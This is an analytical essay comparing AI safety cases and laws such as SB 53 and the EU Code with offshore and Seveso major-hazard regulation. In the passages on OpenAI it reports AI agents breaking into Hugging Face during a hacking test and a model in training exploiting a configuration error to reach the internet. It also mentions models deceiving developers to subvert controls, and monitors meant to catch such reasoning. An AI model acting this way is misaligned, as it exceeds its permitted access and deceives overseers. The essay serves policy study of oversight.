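California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations. It imposes more duties on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Seveso also has two tiers, but it assigns chemical sites to them by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold rather than by revenue.

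Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with third parties and secures its models. It also requires a transparency report no later than the release of a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The developer does not have to demonstrate to an authority that the remaining risk is acceptable, and no agency approves the framework or the report.

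SB 53 also covers companies' internal use of models, a stage that most of the 2024 safety-case proposals treated as secondary. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. The state has no duty to accept or reject the developers' conclusions.

The closest resemblance to offshore law is in enforcement. Kodama and Chen quote a clause under which a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An offshore operator likewise commits an offence if it departs from the procedures in its safety case. But the offshore authority has already accepted those procedures, whereas a Californian developer can write an undemanding framework and comply with it. The developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes any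 material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. On that description, it also requires disclosure but not a regulator's acceptance.

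Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits, which are more frequent than the compliance audits required every three years in process safety management. An audit can reveal that a company has neglected its procedures, but an annual audit does not in itself delay a new model's release until someone has judged its safety.

The clauses of California's SB 53 that Kodama and Chen quote contain no reference to a major-hazard regime. Under both SB 53 and OSHA's process safety management standard, companies may operate without prior approval and face penalties afterwards for violations. However, OSHA's standard sets 14 elements that every covered employer must satisfy, while SB 53 lists topics and lets the developer decide what to promise on each. It is unclear whether the drafters in New York and Illinois looked at chemical or offshore law.

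### How quickly must companies report accidents?

Incident reporting is the feature on which AI rules and major-hazard regimes agree most. The deadlines differ considerably.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
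| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| UK offshore regulations | Major accident, or immediate risk of one | Without delay |

The EU Code allows ten days to report a death, whereas OSHA requires American employers to report a worker's death within eight hours. A longer period may be reasonable for AI, since a model's part in a death may be less obvious than an explosion at a plant. The Code also requires a root cause analysis, progress reports at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

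Like the offshore duty to report an immediate risk, SB 53's reporting duty covers some events that harm nobody. Developers must report when a model deceives them to subvert their controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception.

### Safety cases in company frameworks

Companies have used the term "safety case" more readily than lawmakers have. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows the general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level only after an internal governance body judges its safety case adequate. Outside specialists have reviewed one of the company's safety cases. Anthropic said that safety-case methods inspired the assessments in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

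Other frameworks impose similar conditions without using the term. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an American organisation that tests AI models, found that the policies it examined provided for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before a system with "High" capability is deployed. A system with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. This second threshold applies control at an earlier stage, as offshore law does by requiring a design notification, but OpenAI enforces both thresholds itself.

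In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU Code. The framework cites AI risk-management standards, including ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company can therefore have procedures that resemble a chemical operator's safety management system without having taken them from chemical law.

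Anthropic moved away from the safety-case model in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its policy centres on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which give the company's assessment of the dangers. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An offshore operator whose safety case fails cannot start its platform, even if its competitors are already producing oil.

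### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI moved in the other direction after a series of accidents with its own systems. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which concerns reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers train a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

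The document calls for "structured safety documentation" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It does not call for safety cases to be compulsory, though some accounts describe it that way. OpenAI says the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It says the rigour of aviation and nuclear power is hard to match because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. Its opening explanation of where safety cases come from does not mention chemical plants or offshore oil.

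OpenAI's definition is also looser than the usual one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) keeps the requirement that the argument show a system to be acceptably safe, whereas OpenAI asks for a comprehensive, structured argument about risk, based on evidence. Such an argument could conclude that the risk is high, so OpenAI's wording does not by itself require the argument to show that the system is safe enough.

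The guidelines cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) reports that developers should check training data for tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and keep records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter. If the person on call does not respond to a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

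Bu (2026), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller account of the review procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of the research division, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
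4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is valid.
5. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company activates a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The leader of the run is accountable for the safety case, and OpenAI considers this responsibility in performance reviews. After a severe incident, the company investigates the cause, notifies affected third parties as soon as possible, and publishes its findings.

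Step 2 resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024, except that they wanted outside experts to write it. The whole procedure is close to the voluntary safety-case process that Buhl and colleagues described. The head of safety alone can veto a run, which is a stronger check than a majority vote. But at least two of the three reviewers named are also responsible for research progress. After Piper Alpha, the British government separated the equivalent offshore responsibilities, safety and production.

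The fifth step is the closest match to offshore law because it makes the safety case a condition of continuing, so work stops when the case fails. OpenAI had already made such a stop eight days before the guidelines appeared, after a model in training exploited a configuration error on 20 September to reach the internet. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and later built a control that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds.

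The September guidelines do not cover the use of models inside the company or their public release. By contrast, *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes safety assurance as a process that runs from the start of development until the system is decommissioned. OpenAI partly closed this gap on 18 November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. An internal advisory group may take part in these reviews, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but OpenAI does not say that either body must approve every decision.

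In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the September guidelines as far better than existing practice. But he doubted that carrying out every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, because a list of known risks can leave out the one that matters. He also wanted OpenAI to count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, a position that the offshore reporting rules support.

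Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), reports that OpenAI signed contracts in November for outside scrutiny by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models. OpenAI describes their assessments as "complementing our safety cases". Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors would detect reasoning about such subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

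Like offshore verifiers, these assessors are independent of the team that built the system. However, the law requires an offshore operator to maintain a verification scheme for the platform's life, whereas OpenAI's contracts cover a first phase that the company began voluntarily. Mowshowitz argues that the contracts also fall short of an earlier promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

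The method reached OpenAI partly through staff. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (2026), that Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025 and co-leading its safety-case programme. The institute has also worked on safety cases, so her move suggests that OpenAI took the idea from existing AI research rather than directly from an older industry, although one person's career is not enough to establish this.

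OpenAI had just dismissed the three researchers who wrote the letter, and they said the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak openly about safety. In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), the company replied that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and denied dismissing them for raising concerns. Whichever account is right, neither the EU Code nor the quoted clauses of SB 53 would have given these employees the formal say in a safety case that offshore safety representatives have.

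### Risk reports or safety cases?

Anthropic's choice of risk reports matches a position that two AI safety researchers had defended. Joshua Clymer, lead author on the 2024 paper on safety cases, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, both consider risk reports the better approach in the near term. A risk report sets out the dangers a company has observed, while a safety case tries to convince the reader that the system is safe enough.

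Greenblatt thinks it unlikely that companies could make high-assurance safety cases within about four years. They would need security strong enough to resist the most capable states and a way to deal with models that hide their intentions. If nobody can meet the standard, he expects companies to continue anyway rather than slow down alone. Researchers would then have spent their effort on unfinished safety cases when they could have been collecting evidence of danger that might persuade governments to act.

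Clymer thinks high assurance is possible for today's risk of people using models to make chemical or biological weapons, because safeguards have withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break them. He does not expect it for at least five years for the risk of human extinction from systems far more capable than humans. For those systems, he suggests a chain of trust, in which researchers verify one AI system, use it to help verify a slightly more capable one, and repeat. He believes this could justify more than 90% confidence, but that could still leave a chance of error of almost 10%, about a million times the yearly limit of 1 in 10 million in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues.

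Greenblatt's other main objection is that writing a safety case makes researchers into advocates, who may overlook evidence that a model isn't safe. Clymer says that thinking about safety cases improved his own understanding of risk, for example by drawing his attention to failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur among millions of users. A dissent report may reduce the bias, but people who write risk reports face commercial pressure too, and a company can understate a danger in either a risk report or a safety case.

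Clymer also expects legislators to accept transparency rules more easily than safety case requirements, because safety cases have a reputation in the United States for long documents and slow reviews, and because they restrict development more than a duty to disclose does. The state laws are consistent with this view, since SB 53 requires developers to publish frameworks and summaries of risk assessments but does not require a regulator to accept them.

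Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to using safety cases to slow AI development. Under the scheme he criticises, a company would have to halt if third-party auditors found its argument for deploying a model unconvincing. He argues that blocking deployment does not prevent the theft of a model or the methods behind it, and may stop development too late. He also argues that, since nobody knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to let companies continue. He thinks this would probably lead to official approval for dangerous work. He would prefer immediate limits on the use of AI in AI research.

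The reply on behalf of safety cases is that they put the burden of proof on developers when the evidence is inconclusive. Wasil and colleagues sought this in a 2024 proposal that Clymer also co-wrote. A developer that has to demonstrate safety may not proceed if it cannot do so. If it only has to report risks, someone else, usually with less information, must show that the danger justifies intervention. On this view, Greenblatt's prediction that companies will fail to produce adequate cases is a reason to require safety cases, because the requirement would hold back systems that nobody can show to be safe.

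This reply works only if someone outside the company can reject the safety case and enforce that decision. Greenblatt doubts that governments will create such a power in time, and Westover doubts that auditors would use it well. The reply is therefore a strong argument for legislation like the offshore regime, but a weaker defence of a voluntary safety case that the same company writes and judges.

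Some companies have proposed to share the decision. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that OpenAI also wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. The proposal does not define the first threshold or how a company would pass the check.

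## How good is the evidence that these regimes prevent accidents?

The evidence is favourable but weak. Evaluations of the British offshore regime and the Seveso directives found better safety management, lower estimated risks and few major accidents, but none separated the effect of the law from other changes in the same period. This matters for AI because supporters of safety cases often point to their use in other industries. Buhl and colleagues, for example, note that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power. Wide use is good evidence that companies can write safety cases and regulators can review them, but it is evidence that they prevent accidents only if the industries using them became safer as a result.

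### The offshore evaluation of 1995

HSE evaluated the first offshore regulations two years after they took effect. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) combines five studies. HSE did two from its own records and paid Aberdeen University to do the other three, which covered managers' opinions, workers' opinions and costs. The university chose the companies and kept their names from HSE so that people could answer frankly.

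The researchers interviewed 78 managers at 25 companies. Most supported the regulations, which they said had focused attention on the most serious risks. But only nine of the 21 companies with duties under the regulations said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other 12 named Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha as the main influence. The two influences are hard to separate because the report recommended the regulations and some companies acted before they became law. The survey may understate the burden on small operators because three smaller companies could not spare managers for it.

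The survey of workers drew 1,102 replies, mostly from people waiting for helicopters to their platforms. Seventy-two per cent said that requiring every installation to have an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks, and fewer than 1% felt less confident. However, almost a quarter thought that a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, and more than a fifth thought that HSE wrote it. The workers' confidence is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the safety cases.

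One of HSE's own studies compared risks before and after planned improvements, using 13 safety cases that contained enough figures. The total expected number of deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of that reduction, and the other ten installations together accounted for a reduction of about half a death a year. These figures are predictions from documents that companies wrote to win HSE's acceptance, not counts of accidents. HSE also warned that the regulations were probably not the only cause, since companies were also responding to other laws, commercial pressures and their own analyses of Piper Alpha.

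HSE's records of its safety case reviews are better evidence of cause and effect. By the end of March 1995, its assessors had raised 13 issues that companies had to resolve before acceptance and another 575 that might have prevented acceptance. In response, companies installed or modified equipment, repeated risk assessments and improved the fire protection of escape routes. HSE believed that companies were also more thorough beforehand because they expected this scrutiny, although it could not measure the effect. Both benefits depend on an outside body that can refuse to accept the safety case, and voluntary AI safety cases have no such body.

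Companies spent between £1.19 billion and £1.36 billion complying with the regulations up to the end of 1995, near the low end of HSE's forecast. HSE had predicted benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion by 2006, with only £1.1 billion coming from a lower risk of catastrophe and the rest from fewer ordinary accidents. So the economic argument for the regulations rested mainly on preventing accidents smaller than the one that had prompted them. An AI safety case that covers only catastrophic harm could not count on a similar benefit from preventing smaller accidents.

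### Accident trends in British waters

Supporters of the offshore regime point out that British waters have had no disaster comparable to Piper Alpha since 1988. Steinzor (2011), an American law professor who opposed bringing safety cases to the United States, replies in *Lessons from the North Sea* that a good record on rare disasters can coexist with serious neglect.

The record is also too short to settle the question. Piper Alpha came 23 years after the first major accident in British waters, the sinking of the Sea Gem drilling rig in 1965, which killed 13 people. Suppose that disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha would occur once every 23 years on average without the new regime. If the regime had no effect, the chance of seeing none in the 22 years up to 2010 would be:

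e^(−22/23) ≈ 0.38

If the regime reduced the rate by 90%, which HSE considered achievable, the chance of no disaster would be about 0.91. That is about 2.4 times the chance if the regime had no effect. The absence of a disaster is therefore some evidence that the regime works, but a sceptic could reasonably remain unconvinced.

Other changes may also have helped. The government required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines in 1989, three years before the safety case regulations, and moved safety regulation away from the department that promoted oil production. New rules on fires, wells and emergency response followed in the mid-1990s. Equipment and management methods changed too.

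The more frequent warning signs were less reassuring. HSE inspected about 100 installations to see how well companies were maintaining them, and reported the results in 2007. According to Steinzor, HSE found the plant in poor general condition at more than half of them. Ventilation systems that should keep gas out of the crew's refuge failed to some degree in 64% of tests. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) adds that HSE found the platforms' structures and main oil and gas containment reasonably well controlled.

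HSE's acceptance of safety cases for installations like these did not ensure that companies maintained the equipment the cases relied on. HSE discovered the problem by inspecting platforms rather than by reading documents. It blamed poor auditing, engineers' declining influence within companies, and senior managers who did not understand the danger of operating with degraded equipment.

Steinzor also compared injuries among drilling contractors, using figures from their trade association.

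| Measure | US waters | European waters |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked, 2009 | 33.5 million | 32.9 million |
| Recordable injuries, 2009 | 146 | 121 |
| Injuries that led to time off work, 2009 | 32 | 48 |
| Deaths, 2007 to 2009 | 5 | 1 |

The measures conflict. Companies supplied the figures voluntarily, nobody audited them, and the European column covers other countries' waters as well as Britain's. Injury rates are also a poor guide to the risk of disaster, as Steinzor acknowledges, because slipping on a wet deck and losing control of a well have different causes. The 11 deaths on Deepwater Horizon in April 2010 were more than twice the American total for the previous three years.

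### What do the Seveso figures measure?

The European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025) gives an average of fewer than 22 major accidents a year between 2019 and 2022. The full report, *On the implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025), counts 11,059 Seveso sites in 2022 and describes the low number of accidents as evidence that the directive contributes significantly to safety.

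The figure of 22 seems to include events that were not major accidents. The full report lists 87 events over the four years, or 21.75 a year. Of these, 62 were major accidents, 24 were near misses and one was neither. Major accidents alone averaged 15.5 a year, or about 1.4 per 1,000 sites.

The lower figure is more favourable to the directive, but it may be incomplete. The accident database leaves out cases still under investigation, and member states typically take six months to two years to publish an accident report. The database shows 24 major accidents in 2021 and 6 in 2022, a fall that may partly reflect this delay. The number of deaths is also uncertain, because the text of the report gives 40 for the period while its yearly chart adds up to 24.

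Comparisons over time also have problems. The European Commission compares the 22 events a year with an average of just under 30 for 2005 to 2022. Britain had about 8% of all Seveso sites before it left the European Union, so its departure would have reduced the count even if no site had become safer. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted inspections and may have reduced accidents by reducing industrial activity. Countries also joined the European Union during the longer period, and the directive's scope changed.

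Above all, the figures include no estimate of how many accidents would have happened without the directive. Researchers could test its effect better by comparing sites that hold slightly more of a substance than the directive's threshold quantity with similar sites that hold slightly less, as long as both groups report accidents in the same way.

The enforcement figures are more direct evidence that authorities use their powers. Nine member states prohibited 67 sites from operating between 2019 and 2022 because their preventive measures were seriously deficient. But the directive also requires authorities to test external emergency plans at least every three years, and 21% of the plans had not been tested in that time. Most of the authorities that missed the deadline blamed the pandemic.

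### Do safety cases themselves work?

Most research on safety cases concerns how to write them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, observe that British defence, nuclear and rail projects need a safety case before approval, and that supporters have justified this with theories of argument and plausible appeals to common sense. Researchers have also studied how to structure, review and formalise safety cases. None of this work can establish whether systems with safety cases have fewer accidents than systems certified by other methods.

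Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill looked for such evidence in a 2017 report for NASA, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*. They surveyed more than 50 publications, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and set out the evidence for and against seven benefits claimed for safety cases. The practitioners generally thought the method helped. Their experience is relevant, but they were few and, because they work with safety cases, likely to favour them. Their opinions cannot replace a comparison of accident rates.

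Nancy Leveson made the best-known criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She objected that nobody had carefully compared safety cases with other approaches, and that most papers gave opinions or explained how to write a case. She also warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety, whereas one doing a hazard analysis looks for ways the system could hurt someone. If a safety case is written after the design is finished, any danger it reveals will also be expensive to remove.

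Defenders of safety cases can partly answer this criticism with procedures that reduce the bias, such as the offshore design notification and OpenAI's dissent report. But these procedures do not show how safety cases compare with other methods.

Wassyng, Maibaum and colleagues argued in *Software Certification: Is There a Case against Safety Cases?* (2011) that if every developer constructs its own argument, a regulator must work out what each one means and whether its evidence is sufficient. They wanted standards that specify in advance what evidence a type of product needs. Such standards would make reviews more consistent, but engineers would have to know which evidence matters, and AI researchers do not yet agree on that.

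The Nimrod Review, which the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, described the failure of a safety case. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot air duct, a danger present in the design for decades.

BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified" without making this clear to the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without examining it properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the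 fire risk and prevented the crash.

The Nimrod Review is evidence against bad safety cases and careless acceptance of them, but not against safety cases in general. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping them, but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. An AI company could repeat the mistakes made with Nimrod by treating a model's use without incident as proof that it is safe, or by appointing an outside reviewer who merely endorses the company's conclusions.

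These problems persist. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins 2025) lists confirmation bias, after-the-fact assurance and paperwork exercises as weaknesses of current practice. Hawkins expects better ways of producing safety cases to help more than new notations or tools. If he is right, the argument trees and templates AI researchers have developed address the smaller part of the problem.

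People in the offshore industry have similar doubts. Thompson and Taylor were consultants at ERM, a firm that advises companies on safety cases. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) describes documents of 800 to 1,000 pages that remain "on the shelf unused and unread by most of the workforce". Safety specialists at the regulator each want technical detail on their own subject, and other legal requirements add material on topics such as lighting, washbasins and rest rooms. The number of regulations also grew from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015.

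Thompson and Taylor would keep the regime, and they accept that writing a safety case during design reduces risk. They would build the safety case around major accidents and the equipment that prevents them, with links to other records, and possibly add a short version for workers. They give no data on how many workers read safety cases or whether shorter ones prevent more accidents. But a worker who has never seen the safety case cannot notice that it no longer matches the platform, so the complaint is about safety as well as convenience.

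### Should the United States have copied the offshore regime?

The closest precedent for applying the regime to AI is the American debate after Deepwater Horizon. In 2010 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a safety case with each application for a new offshore drilling lease, but it did not become law. The federal regulator instead required companies to run safety and environmental management systems, a rule closer to process safety management.

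Steinzor gave several reasons against adopting safety cases:

- The public could not read them. Access was limited to the company, its consultants, the regulator and, in some circumstances, workers' representatives.
- British law tolerated too much risk and valued lives too cheaply.
- Consultants wrote complicated risk calculations far from the platforms, so the documents did not reflect workers' knowledge.
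- The US regulator had about 55 inspectors for 3,500 offshore facilities, or one for every 64.
- BP had long experience of the British regime, yet it was responsible for the well that blew out in the Gulf of Mexico.

Her second reason is the weakest. She treats a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of death as the standard, although under ALARP it is only the upper limit. She also treats £1 million, about $1.58 million, as the most a company must spend to save a life, and contrasts it with the $8.8 million that the US Environmental Protection Agency used. Yet she cites British guidance that multiplies the £1 million by six, which gives about $9.5 million, slightly more than the American figure.

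In HSE's 1995 survey, 15 of 16 oil companies said that the British regulations had improved their operations abroad. BP's record makes it doubtful that companies reliably behave as well where the British regulator has no authority. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and an independent panel found serious weaknesses in BP's management of process safety.

Instead of safety cases, Steinzor wanted rules requiring the best available fail-safe equipment, training in its use, public documents, and civil and criminal liability strong enough to influence senior managers. Requiring fail-safe equipment is practical for an oil well, where engineers know what a blowout preventer must do, but no equivalent equipment yet exists for the most serious risks from advanced AI.

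Paterson, who teaches energy law at the University of Aberdeen, defended the British approach without recommending that the United States copy it in full. He based his argument partly on Britain's experience with an industry code of practice, which had no legal force when the Sea Gem sank, and then with detailed rules. Officials took eight years to write all the rules. The well-control rules came last, in 1980, after several large oil fields had begun production. Lord Cullen later concluded that such rules encouraged companies to comply with the text rather than look for dangers on their own platforms.

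Paterson thought that detailed rules would be even harder to write for the more complex industry of 2011, and that a safety-case regulator has the more manageable task of finding the risks that companies are overlooking. He accepted that HSE's maintenance findings were deeply troubling, but saw them as a failure of implementation. He thought a safety-case regulator must be at least as active as one that enforces detailed rules, and must check that concern about costs does not lead companies to overlook danger. He also noted that the 2005 regulations had strengthened workers' involvement by requiring companies to summarise how they consulted the workforce when reviewing and revising a safety case.

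His history supports using safety cases for AI in one respect, because AI also changes faster than officials can write technical rules. But it is just as much a reason not to rely on voluntary codes. Steinzor and Paterson disagreed about whether to adopt the regime, but both thought it would fail without a capable and well-resourced regulator.

### Which conditions do AI regulators meet?

The table compares the main conditions from the two articles and from the history of the offshore regime with the position of AI regulators in late 2026.

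| Condition | Position for frontier AI | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator can refuse the case before operation | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model but does not approve it first; the US state laws require no approval | No |
| Regulator has technical expertise | The UK AI Security Institute has relevant experts but cannot accept or refuse a safety case; companies know most about their own models | Partly |
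| Enough staff for the number of companies | The EU rules may cover only 5 to 15 providers at first, but each may submit several long reports and update them often | Possibly |
| Safety regulation is separate from promotion | The EU AI Office supervises companies and also supports AI innovation | No |
| Workers take part | Protection for whistleblowers, but no right to be consulted on the safety case | Mostly no |
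| The public can see the documents | California requires published frameworks and summaries; the EU Code requires summaries only for some models | Partly |
| Penalties influence senior managers | EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover; California's limit is $1 million per violation | Partly |

Staffing may be easier for AI than it was for the Gulf of Mexico, because a regulator with 50 specialists could assign several to each major developer. Expertise is harder to obtain, because AI regulators lack the established engineering knowledge that HSE could draw on. In guidance that Steinzor quotes, HSE says conventional risk assessment suits the offshore industry because its "hazards and consequences are well understood". Where knowledge is lacking, as with some genetically modified plants, HSE says a more precautionary approach may be appropriate. The hazards of frontier AI are also poorly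 understood, so a regulator that follows HSE's reasoning could justify demanding stronger evidence from an AI developer than from an oil company.

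## What did safety-assurance specialists find wrong with AI safety cases?

Safety assurance is the engineering discipline of developing and reviewing the grounds for believing that a system is acceptably safe. The specialists who examined AI safety cases support the method in principle, but object that AI researchers have adopted the name and the diagrams while leaving out much of the engineering work behind them.

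Two detailed criticisms appeared in 2026. In March, Feakins and colleagues at the University of York criticised the AI literature as a whole. In April, a team of outside reviewers published its assessment of a safety case that Google DeepMind had written for one of its models. York's connection with the subject goes back to at least 1999, when Tim Kelly, whose handbook chapter Buhl and colleagues relied on, wrote his doctoral thesis on safety arguments there.

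### Does experience in other industries still count?

Feakins and colleagues listed 13 documents on AI safety cases, including the papers by Clymer, Buhl and Goemans and the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They noted that none of this work had gone through formal peer review. They reconstructed the reasoning behind it as follows:

1. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
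2. These industries have techniques that AI developers can adopt.
3. Developers should therefore use safety cases for frontier AI.

Feakins and colleagues argue that if developers adopt none of the techniques, the experience of other industries is no longer a reason to use safety cases, and developers should find another name for the evidence they present at release.

AI researchers have not gone that far. Clymer and colleagues base their procedure on failure modes and effects analysis, and they summarise safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of flow chart that engineers use to connect claims with evidence. Feakins and colleagues accept that every article they surveyed draws on safety-critical methods or literature. Their argument is therefore more convincing as a claim that the more of the method developers leave out, the less they can rely on the experience of industries that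 used all of it. For example, a developer that copied the flow charts but not the search for hazards would have a well-organised argument that left out some of the dangers.

Even if AI safety cases copied the original method exactly, the evidence that safety cases work would still be weak. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues concede this in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). Ibrahim Habli also wrote the March 2026 criticism with two co-authors.

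### Safety at release or throughout the life cycle?

Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that AI developers mostly write safety cases after building a model, to justify releasing it. Engineers start a conventional safety case early in development and maintain it until they decommission the system.

The specialists contrast the AI safety cases they criticise with the way aircraft engines are made safe. An engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as those for bird strikes are only one step among many. In the criticised safety cases, the developer argues that a model is safe because evaluators did not find it doing anything dangerous.

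Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to cover earlier choices as well. For instance, a developer could filter information about weapons out of the training data. Before development starts, managers could also consider whether to build a model that performs better but whose reasoning people cannot read.

This charge largely fits the paper by Clymer and colleagues. They mention only briefly that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about further training. They cover the period after release better. Their safety case applies to a limited "deployment window", and a developer that wants to extend the window needs a new assessment.

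The charge is less accurate about Buhl and colleagues. They explain that in some settings a developer writes the safety case before building the system and updates it throughout the system's life. Their main example is deployment, but they say a safety case could also inform a decision to begin a training run. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but consider it too brief.

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows why they might think so. It includes the training data and fine-tuning in the system's scope, but its evidence consists of a report on possible risks, expert advice on capability limits, test results, a red-team report and a forecast of future gains in capability. None of this concerns whether the developer made safe choices during training.

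Evidence about how a developer designed and trained a model could support an inability argument independently of tests, which cover only a sample of situations. The argument might not need that evidence if tests proved that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. AI developers would find the evidence hard to supply, because they cannot trace a model's behaviour to particular decisions as an engineer can with an engine. Habli and colleagues themselves say that designing for safety may be one of the hardest objectives to achieve with frontier AI.

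Feakins and colleagues also criticise a 2025 paper by Hilton, Irving and others at the UK AI Security Institute for its idea of a separate "pretraining safety case", which they think would divide a process whose stages depend on one another. Offshore law also has separate submissions for different stages, beginning with the design notification, so there is precedent for the separation itself. The danger is that a later document might ignore what developers learned earlier.

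Their other objection to Hilton's paper is more persuasive. They read it as implying that evidence about a company's organisation and training culture matters only for less capable systems. They suggest that this evidence matters more when a system is powerful and hard to understand, because people then depend more on the competence of the company that runs it.

These differences can mislead other researchers about what a safety case is. Bowen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that British military standards from 1997 let evaluators stop testing once they have confirmed one compelling safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that military engineers keep reassessing a system until it leaves service. They suspect the AI literature's emphasis on release contributed to the mistake.

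### Hazards before catastrophes

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers identify the hazards, eliminate those they can, reduce the risk from the rest, and document the risk that remains. Many keep a log of each hazard and the work needed to control it, called a hazard log.

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers define hazards inconsistently because they concentrate on catastrophes. Clymer and colleagues, for example, describe a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether accidentally giving a model the wrong goal counts as a hazardous event only once the possible damage reaches billions of dollars, and who would decide. An engineer could avoid the problem by logging the flaw as soon as anyone notices it and estimating its severity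 separately.

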